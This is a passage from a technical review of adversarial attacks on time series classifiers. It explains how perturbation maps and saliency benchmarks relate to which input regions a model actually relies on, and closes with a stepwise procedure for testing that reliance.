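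Clean accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.943, a difference of one window (279 correct instead of 278). Fink and colleagues suggest that the attacked windows act as extra training data, which is useful when only 1,689 labelled examples exist. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) gives some support for this, since it found that adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy for image classifiers with little training data and lowered it when data were plentiful. One window is too small a difference to confirm the explanation here, so it is safer to conclude only that fine-tuning did no measurable harm to clean accuracy, which is still a good result for a defence.

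### One perturbation for many overlapping windows

An operator doesn't act on a single window, since a one-second drop in the channeling probability would probably look like a glitch. To mislead the operator, a perturbation has to fool the classifier for many windows in a row. Fink and colleagues call the resulting run of wrong predictions an adversarial sequence.

Overlap makes this harder than attacking each window separately. Suppose each window is three readings long and the series has five. The third reading then belongs to all three windows, and must have the same value in each after it is perturbed. If fooling the classifier on the first window requires a higher third reading and fooling it on the last requires a lower one, the perturbation has to be a compromise. Each window is also normalised with its own mean and standard deviation, so the same change in the signal reaches the network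 at a slightly different size in each window.

An adversarial sequence is smooth if consecutive lists of class probabilities stay close together. The distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, so moving from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) counts as 0.2. A smooth sequence would look more natural on the operator's screen than one with abrupt changes.

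As a demonstration, Fink and colleagues chose one recorded scan containing all three classes. They optimised a single perturbation to lower the channeling probability in 16 consecutive windows, using the same budget per reading as in the main tests. The predictions in that region changed from channeling to partial well. The probabilities also changed smoothly, although the attack did not require this.

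This shows that such a perturbation can exist, but not how common it is. The test used one scan, and the perturbation was designed to cause a missed detection, the less harmful error. False detections of channeling remain untested at the sequence level.

The persistence is also not very surprising. If a window has 200 readings, the first and last of 16 consecutive windows share 185 of them. Convolution followed by global averaging gives nearly the same output when a pattern moves by one step, so a perturbation that fools one window should often fool the next. Fink and colleagues propose that adversarial sequences arise naturally from single adversarial examples for this reason. Their demonstration doesn't test this, because the attack optimised all 16 windows together. A direct test would be to compute a perturbation for one window, leave it unchanged as the window moves, and count how many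 predictions stay wrong.

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, distinguish an attacker who perturbs each reading once from a stronger one who can perturb it again in every window. Sensor noise resembles the first, because it enters a reading only once. They prove a guarantee against both for a network that adds Gaussian noise to its input. If the perturbations have an average L2 size of ε per reading, the network's average performance over the whole stream changes by at most

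$$w\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where w is the window length, σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and erf is the Gauss error function. The bound doesn't get worse as the stream gets longer, but it does get worse with longer windows. For w = 200, it exceeds 1, and so guarantees nothing, once ε is above about 1.3% of σ. It would be of little use for a classifier with windows that long unless the added noise were much larger than the perturbations.

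### Perturbation maps after preprocessing

Fink and colleagues do not analyse where their perturbations fall, but their results affect how to draw and read a perturbation map. Changes in the padding give no information about the signal, as with the blank cells in the intensive-care records. A uniform shift of a normalised window is also uninformative, because the deployed software would remove it.

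Even when an attack is restricted to possible inputs, its apparent pattern depends on which values are plotted. Suppose an attack on the raw window (1, 2, 3) raises only the last reading, to 3.3. After standardization, the network's input goes from (−1.22, 0, 1.22) to (−1.17, −0.11, 1.27), so the changes are about 0.06, −0.11 and 0.05. A map of the network's input would show the largest change at the second step, where the raw signal didn't change. To show which readings an attack altered, a map has to plot changes in the raw signal, with each channel in units of its own standard deviation.

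The noise model itself affects the pattern in such a map. At every time step, the changes in the two channels differ by at most 0.04 standard deviations, so the two rows of the map look almost the same wherever the shared part of the change is near its limit of 0.10. This would happen even if the network's output did not depend on the detector at the crystal. The attack would still perturb that channel by at least 0.08 standard deviations at those steps, because the noise model ties it to the other channel.

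## What a perturbation map shows about the regions a model uses

As with the LHC noise model, at least part of the pattern in each of the other six cases could have come from something other than what the classifier had learned.

| Case | Constraint on the attack | Pattern | The researchers' reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark datasets | At most 0.1 per step | FGSM moves nearly every step by the same amount | The networks are vulnerable; no claim about location | The sign operation |
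| Heart recordings | Smoothness | Gentle waves, mostly between the peaks in *ECGadv* | Cardiologists judge the peaks, so their readings stay the same | Most of each beat lies between the peaks, and the penalty discourages moving a peak |
| Segments and frequencies | Nearly all of the change on a chosen segment, without slow components | Fast oscillation on that segment | The segment is the best place to attack | The attack's own formula |
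| Time warping | Cost along a random alignment path | Shifts in timing as well as height | Warping reaches examples that L2 attacks miss | The random path, and the steepness of the curve |
| Intensive-care records | L1 penalty | A few cells, mostly in the last hours | Measurement errors there matter most | Fading LSTM gradients, the L1 threshold and padding |
| Brain signals (P300 speller) | One template, first 350 milliseconds, up to 15 Hz | A waveform that works only at the right delay after a flash | Tiny noise can control the speller | The filter and window, for its shape but not for the effect of delay |
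| LHC crystals | A shared and a separate noise budget | No published map | Robust accuracy only | The shared budget would make both channels look alike |

None of the attack studies in the table tests reliance. Testing it would mean replacing the information in a region and checking whether the prediction changes.

The cases differ in how freely the attack could choose a location. Gu and colleagues fixed the location almost completely in advance, so a map of their perturbations shows little about the classifier. Sun and colleagues' attack could change any cell, so their maps depend more on the model, although fading gradients and padding also favour recent hours. The evidence is strongest for the speller template, because it stopped working when the researchers delayed it.

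### Sensitivity and reliance in the linear example

The linear classifier with weights (0.5, −2, 1, 0.5) shows how much sensitivity and reliance can differ. Suppose the constant b is −2 and the series is x = (6, 0, 1, 0). Each step adds its value times its weight to the score, and a positive score means class A.

| Step | Value | Weight | Contribution | Score if the value becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
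| 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The contributions add up to 4, and the constant brings the score down to 2. The smallest L1 attack raises the second step from 0 to 1, which is enough to reach the boundary, even though that step contributes nothing to the original score. The first step contributes 3 and is the only one whose removal changes the label to B, but a map of the L1 attack would be blank there.

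The first and fourth steps have the same weight, so the classifier is equally sensitive to both, although one contributes 3 and the other contributes nothing. Any map made from the gradient alone would show the same value for both steps.

This comparison treats zero as the neutral value, which isn't always appropriate. Suppose the average series in the training data is (6, 1, 1, 0), which scores 0. Replacing the first step with its average changes nothing, because 6 is the average there. Replacing the second step with its average lowers the score from 2 to 0. Compared with the average series, this one belongs to class A entirely because its second value is unusually low, so the L1 map is correct to mark the second step.

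A claim that a model relies on a region therefore has to state what values replaced the original ones. Replacing values with zero in a z-normalised series sets them to that series' mean over time, which may be far from the usual value at a given step. In an aligned heartbeat, for example, zero would be very unusual at the R peak.

### The case for treating a map as evidence

Whatever its limits, the input gradient is an exact local fact about the model. Many networks are linear in pieces, and within the piece that contains the input, the gradient gives the exact effect of any change. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, prove that each logit z of such a network also splits into two parts:

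$$z = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial z}{\partial b_k}$$

The b values are the constants inside the network. In the linear example, the two parts are 4 and −2. Multiplying the gradient by the input therefore gives contributions like those in the table, with zero as the baseline. But in a network, these contributions don't reliably predict the effect of setting a value to zero, because doing so can move the input into another piece with different slopes.

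If a sparse attack flips a prediction by changing 27 of 912 cells, the prediction must depend on at least some of those 27, because the rest stayed the same. Anyone can check this by running the altered record through the model, without trusting the method that found the changes. Some of the changes may be unnecessary, and changing other sets of cells might also flip the prediction.

There is also a link between robustness and maps that people find easier to interpret. Etmann and colleagues define the robustness of an input as its L2 distance from the nearest input with a different label. They then define the alignment between the input x and the gradient g of the predicted class's score:

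$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|_2}$$

For inputs of a given size, alignment is highest when the gradient has the same shape as the input. In a linear two-class model with no constant, alignment equals robustness. In the example, they differ because the constant is −2. The alignment is 4/2.35, or about 1.71, and the robustness is 2/2.35, or about 0.85.

To test the link on networks, they trained 16 digit classifiers and fine-tuned a photograph classifier at seven settings, varying the penalty on the size of the loss gradient. Stronger penalties make a network more robust. Median alignment rose with median robustness, although it levelled off for the digits. But individual photographs showed no visible correlation between the two, so the robustness of one prediction is little help in judging whether its map resembles the input.

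A perturbation map that resembles the input doesn't necessarily show what the model uses, either. Etmann and colleagues note that where an image is zero, the gradient affects the alignment only through the norm in the denominator, even if the model responds to the absence of something there. The second step of the linear example is such a place. Shifting or rescaling the data also changes the alignment, so z-normalisation alone can alter it.

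Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain why robust networks often have sparse gradient maps. The damage from an L∞ attack depends on the L1 norm of the gradient, so training on attacked inputs acts much like an L1 penalty on the gradient, which makes the gradient sparser. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks, in the limit of unlimited data and neurons and an attack budget approaching zero. The proof uses an objective that matches adversarial training exactly only for certain losses.

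An adversarially trained network with a sparse perturbation map is less sensitive outside the regions the map highlights. But this sparsity comes partly from the norm used in training. If two classifiers are equally accurate, L∞ training tends to select the one with the sparser gradient. The map therefore shouldn't be used to identify which regions matter to the ordinary network that the trained one replaces.

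### Variation between maps

A perturbation map can change a great deal while the model and the data stay the same. It changed with the norm in the linear example, with the direction in the intensive-care attack, and with the starting point in PGD on images.

Comparing maps made with different attack settings is useful because if a region stands out under several norms, in both directions and from many starting points, no single one of those choices can explain it. But maps can also agree because they share a fault, since fading gradients affect every attack on an LSTM and padding affects every attack on a padded record.

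### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Even a stable region may not contain the feature a person would expect. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that classifiers learn patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. People usually can't see these patterns. With the two classes coded as y = +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive under the worst perturbation within the attacker's budget. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

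They tested this on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each training image, they chose a target class at random, perturbed the image until a standard network predicted that class, and changed the label to that class. A perturbed photograph of a dog might now have the label "cat" while still looking like a dog. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

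In a second version, the original class determined the target class, so every dog image might be given the target "cat". A network that learned from the visible objects would then misclassify almost every ordinary photograph, but the new network classified 43.7% of them correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the true classes of ordinary photographs.

These results support both sides. They show that a perturbation can reflect what a network learned from the data even when it looks like noise, so a region that makes no sense to a doctor may still matter to the model. They also show why a location is hard to interpret. If an ECG perturbation falls on the P wave, the map would be the same whether the classifier is responding to the shape of that wave or to a faint trace of the recording equipment that happens to be easiest to alter there.

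*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of fragile pattern. Some look meaningless alone but are entangled with meaningful ones, while others are artefacts of the dataset. A perturbation on the P wave could involve either kind, but only the first would interest a cardiologist.

Ilyas and colleagues also warn that methods designed to make explanations easier to understand can hide the patterns a standard network uses. The smooth attacks on heart recordings carry this risk because their maps look like physiology but nearly exclude any rapid pattern the classifier may have learned.

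However, perturbations do not always contain predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates perturbations that exploit patterns in the data from those that exploit a quirk of one trained network. The researchers trained four more copies of each network they attacked, starting from different random weights. If a perturbation hardly changes the average output of the four copies, it probably exploits a quirk. They measured the change relative to the typical difference between normal images of the two classes.

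On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 3/255 of the pixel range, 39.6% of the successful perturbations changed the copies' output by less than a tenth of that typical difference, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Small perturbations were therefore much more likely to exploit quirks. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips may be more likely to stop at a quirk. This is a problem for minimal-perturbation attacks, which researchers often prefer for maps because they change the input as little as possible.

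Crawford and colleagues also made perturbations designed not to affect the copies. When they applied small rotations, crops and similar random changes to these images, 85.7% went back to their original label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples. New networks trained on the non-transferable examples, with the target classes as labels, reached accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

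By comparison, the smoothed ECG perturbations of Han and colleagues look less like quirks, because most still worked after the researchers added noise. But that test was mild, and nobody tried the perturbations on retrained copies of the model.

Retrained copies of most time series classifiers are easy to make. But Crawford and colleagues warn that their measure may fail when performance varies a lot between training runs, which is likely on datasets with only a few dozen training series.

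### A benchmark with known answers

With real data, nobody knows for certain which values a network uses, so it is hard to tell a good map from a bad one. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built datasets with useful information in known places. They used them to test saliency methods, which give every input value an importance score, including the plain input gradient. The benchmark did not include adversarial perturbations, but gradient attacks start from the same derivatives as the plain input gradient.

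Each series had 50 channels and 50 steps. The researchers added 1 to a block of cells or subtracted 1 from it, as in their earlier tests of LSTMs. They combined ten layouts of the block with seven kinds of random process to make 70 datasets. They then compared ten saliency methods and a random ranking on four architectures: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention to its inputs, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy.

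One test measured whether the highest scores fell inside the block. Another replaced the highest-scoring cells with fresh random values and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. The table gives results for the convolutional network on two layouts, one with the block fixed in the middle and one where it moved between series. The location score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The second number in each table entry is the average accuracy as more cells were replaced, so a lower number means a faster fall.

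| Method | Middle block: location / accuracy | Moving block: location / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 / 64.9% | 0.225 / 95.4% |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.294 / 64.0% | 0.241 / 92.9% |
| DeepSHAP (compares the input with reference inputs) | 0.344 / 68.3% | 0.288 / 94.1% |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 / 62.2% | 0.335 / 84.0% |

All the location scores are low. Across the benchmark, the methods usually found the right time steps but not the right channels within them. If one cell at a step had a high score, almost every other channel at that step did too. The architecture affected the results more than the choice of method did. For the LSTM, masking the highest-scoring cells lowered accuracy no more clearly than masking cells by a random ranking.

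The two tests also rank the methods differently. On the middle block, SmoothGrad lowered accuracy faster than DeepSHAP but had a worse location score. Ismail and colleagues found that, in most cases, the methods with the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall. A map can therefore score well on a removal test even if it highlights the wrong places.

Redundancy is one reason accuracy can stay high. In the larger layouts, more than 35% of the 2,500 cells, or at least 875, carry the signal. Suppose a classifier adds up all these cells with equal weights and the background is independent Gaussian noise. If nine tenths of the 875 cells are replaced with noise, the remaining signal is still about three standard deviations from zero, and the classifier is right 99.8% of the time, even though it uses every one of those cells.

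The rescaling in the last row, the researchers' proposed remedy, masks one time step at a time and measures how much the whole saliency map changes, then does the same for channels and multiplies the two scores. This improved all the results in the table. But the published algorithm masks a channel over the whole series, so each channel gets the same score at every step that passes the first stage. If channel 1 matters only at step 10 and channel 2 only at step 40, the product also highlights channel 1 at step 40. The method suits the benchmark's rectangular blocks better than it would suit many real signals.

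### Criticism of the benchmark

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the same method to generate three datasets with 20 channels and 100 time steps. The signal was in a block of ten channels by ten steps, or 5% of the cells. A ridge classifier, a linear model that ignores the order of the time steps, had 100% accuracy on all three datasets, and its weights ranked the block's cells perfectly. A modified ResNet had 100%, 83% and 82% accuracy.

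They recommend against using these datasets to study time series classification or explanations. The result shows that the data contain no real time series problem, since adding up the values in a fixed block is enough to classify them. But an easy dataset can still expose a bad map. If a method can't find a constant shift in a fixed block that an accurate network has learned, there is little reason to trust it on heartbeats. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the method can be trusted there.

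*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a newer software package that makes more varied tests possible. The package adds a pulse, an oscillation or another feature to a background signal and records where that feature is. According to Baer, researchers had previously created their own synthetic data from scratch for each study. Baer also warns that a network may learn shortcuts, which are unintended differences between the classes, instead of the planted feature.

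Normalisation can create such a shortcut, and the package's example may contain one. Each series has 100 steps of noise. One class gets a pulse in a 30-step window, and the other gets an oscillation that completes three cycles. The pulse raises the series' mean, but the oscillation doesn't. If the package z-normalises each series separately, every step outside the pulse's window moves down. A classifier could then tell the classes apart partly from steps that the recorded answer marks as irrelevant, and an accurate map would get a poor score.

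Training the model differently can also improve the maps. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* reports better results on Ismail and colleagues' benchmark for the attention LSTM and the convolutional network, while transformers had the worst interpretability. As with adversarial training, the better map describes the newly trained network, not the original one.

### Tests that remove or replace data

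A removal test on real data needs replacement values, which can affect the result as much as the missing information does. The zeros had this effect in the test of BrainOmni. Ismail and colleagues avoided the problem because they knew the random process that generated their data, but nobody knows the process that generates real data such as heartbeats.

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) compared five explanation methods on four datasets and found that the effect of replacing data can differ greatly between classes. This could happen with the actors' hand movements, where only actors without a gun produce a dip at the end. Replacing that stretch with a flat line would remove the dip but barely change the recordings of actors with guns. The test would then suggest that the stretch matters only for actors without guns, even if the classifier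 uses it for both classes.

Baer et al. (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, studied the problem with synthetic series, where they could compare removal tests with the known locations. Trying several kinds of replacement and reporting each class separately would at least reveal this kind of imbalance.

Retraining on the selected time points avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. *TimeSliver* (2026) ranked the time points, kept only the highest-ranked ones, and retrained four architectures on them. This measures how much useful information the chosen points contain, but not whether the original model used them. In the benchmark example with 875 informative cells, a network retrained on any nine of them could reach 99.9% accuracy, so nearly any selection from that block would score very well, whatever the original network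 relied on.

The order of removal also matters. *ShapeX* (2025) tested explanations on 112 UCR datasets by replacing the lowest-ranked steps first. If accuracy falls slowly, the remaining steps are enough for the classifier. Removing the highest-ranked steps first tests whether the classifier stays accurate without them. When the data are redundant, a region can be sufficient for the prediction without being necessary, so it helps to run the test both ways.

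Averages can hide how much the effect of corrupting a region varies between series. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore examines the whole distribution of score drops when researchers corrupt the most relevant time steps. An average drop of 0.3 could mean a drop of 0.3 for every series, or 0.6 for half of them and nothing for the rest. Only the first case would justify a general statement about the region.

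A random map is an essential control because, without one, an explanation that is barely better than random can look successful. Serramazza and colleagues replaced the regions that each explanation ranked highest, measured the accuracy of three independent classifiers, and rescaled the results so that the best explanation scored 1 and the worst 0. On recordings of people doing an overhead weightlifting exercise, the best explanation scored 1.00 and a random map 0.07. On recordings of jumps, the random map scored 0.99, almost as high as the best explanation.

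On the lifting data, one explanation method ranked the hips as the most important channels, though experts consider the elbows and wrists more useful. Classifiers trained on a single hip channel were also less accurate than those trained on an elbow or wrist. The map could be wrong, or it could accurately show that the network had learned to use the hips, just as some EEG models use electrodes contaminated by eye movements. Replacing the hip channels in that network's input could help tell which is true, since expert knowledge isn't enough.

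*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* reported in 2026 that predictions and explanations can change independently of each other, so an attacker can make it harder to tell which regions a model uses.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different prediction. For an intensive-care patient, it might be "the model would have predicted survival if lactate had fallen over the last six hours". Finding one is mathematically close to a minimal-perturbation attack, because both look for a small change that flips the prediction.

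Unlike an adversarial example, a counterfactual has to be plausible. An adversarial example's new prediction is a mistake because the true class stays the same, but a counterfactual may change the true class, so its new prediction can be correct. In the lactate example, the true class should change, because a patient whose lactate falls is more likely to survive.

In the linear example, the smallest L1 attack raises the second step from 0 to 1. Suppose real series never contain negative values and always equal 0 at the second step. The attack then produces an impossible series. The smallest plausible L1 change lowers the first step from 6 to 4 and the third from 1 to 0, which gives (4, 0, 0, 0) and a score of 0. This change has an L1 size of 3 instead of 1, and it alters exactly the two steps that contributed to the original score.

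The match is partly luck. If negative values were allowed at the third step, a smaller change would be possible that leaves the first step alone. Plausibility rules shape a counterfactual map just as norms shape an adversarial one, so any interpretation has to account for them. These rules are hard to write down for real signals. If a second network scores plausibility, optimisation may produce signals that fool it too.

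A simple alternative for time series is to copy a segment from a real series in another class into the original series, and lengthen the segment until the prediction changes. This comes closer than an adversarial attack to testing which regions the classifier relies on, because the segment contains real information about the other class. But the segment may include steps that didn't need to change, and a jump where it meets the original series could also affect the prediction. The resulting map also partly shows how the two series happen to differ.

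Neither kind of map is likely to mark a measurement that the model wrongly ignores. Finding such faults requires changing the input in ways that should affect the model's output in a known way, as Pias and colleagues did with dangerous vital signs.

### A procedure for reading a map

In the earlier smartwatch recording, a perturbation that changes the classifier's output from "walking" to "running" falls almost entirely in the fourth second of one accelerometer axis. The following tests would show whether the classifier uses that second to recognise walking.

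1. **Vary the attack.** Attack the raw recording under L1, L2 and L∞ limits, from several random starting points. Push walking towards each of the other activities, and push the other activities towards walking. Plot the changes to the raw signal in units of each channel's standard deviation. If the patch appears only under L1, it is probably a product of the norm.

2. **Compare other locations.** The recording has six channels and lasts ten seconds, so it contains 60 one-second blocks. Run a new attack restricted to each block, with the same budget, and see where the fourth second ranks. In a longer recording, a random sample of blocks would do. Repeat the comparison on an untrained network with the same architecture. If the same block wins there, training did not create the preference.

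3. **Replace the information.** Without any attack, replace the fourth second of that axis with the same second from other recordings. Use other people's walking in one condition and running, standing or badminton in another. The walking replacements show how much damage the splice does by itself. Any further effect in the second condition comes from information about the activity. Then do the reverse, keeping the fourth second and replacing everything else, since other parts of the recording may contain the same information.

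4. **Retrain the network.** Train several copies from different random starting weights and repeat the first three tests on each. Also try the original perturbation on the copies. If the patch appears in only one network, it may still matter to anyone using that network, but it isn't evidence about how people walk.

5. **Plant a known feature.** Add an artificial pattern to real recordings of one class, train the same kind of network on them, and check that the map finds it. Place it early, in the middle and late, because an LSTM may use an early pattern that its gradients barely show. Then train another network with the planted window blanked out. If the other data contain no class information, this network should do no better than chance, and any higher accuracy reveals a shortcut.

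If the block passes the first two tests and fails the third, the classifier is sensitive there, but there is no evidence that it relies on what the fourth second normally contains. Passing the third test as well would provide that evidence. Suppose replacing the fourth second with data from running changes the predicted label of 40% of walking recordings, while replacing it with other walking data changes 5%. The classifier then relies on that second to distinguish walking from running, at least in some recordings. The BasicMotions test set has only 40 recordings in four classes, so the experiment would need far more data to establish such a difference reliably.
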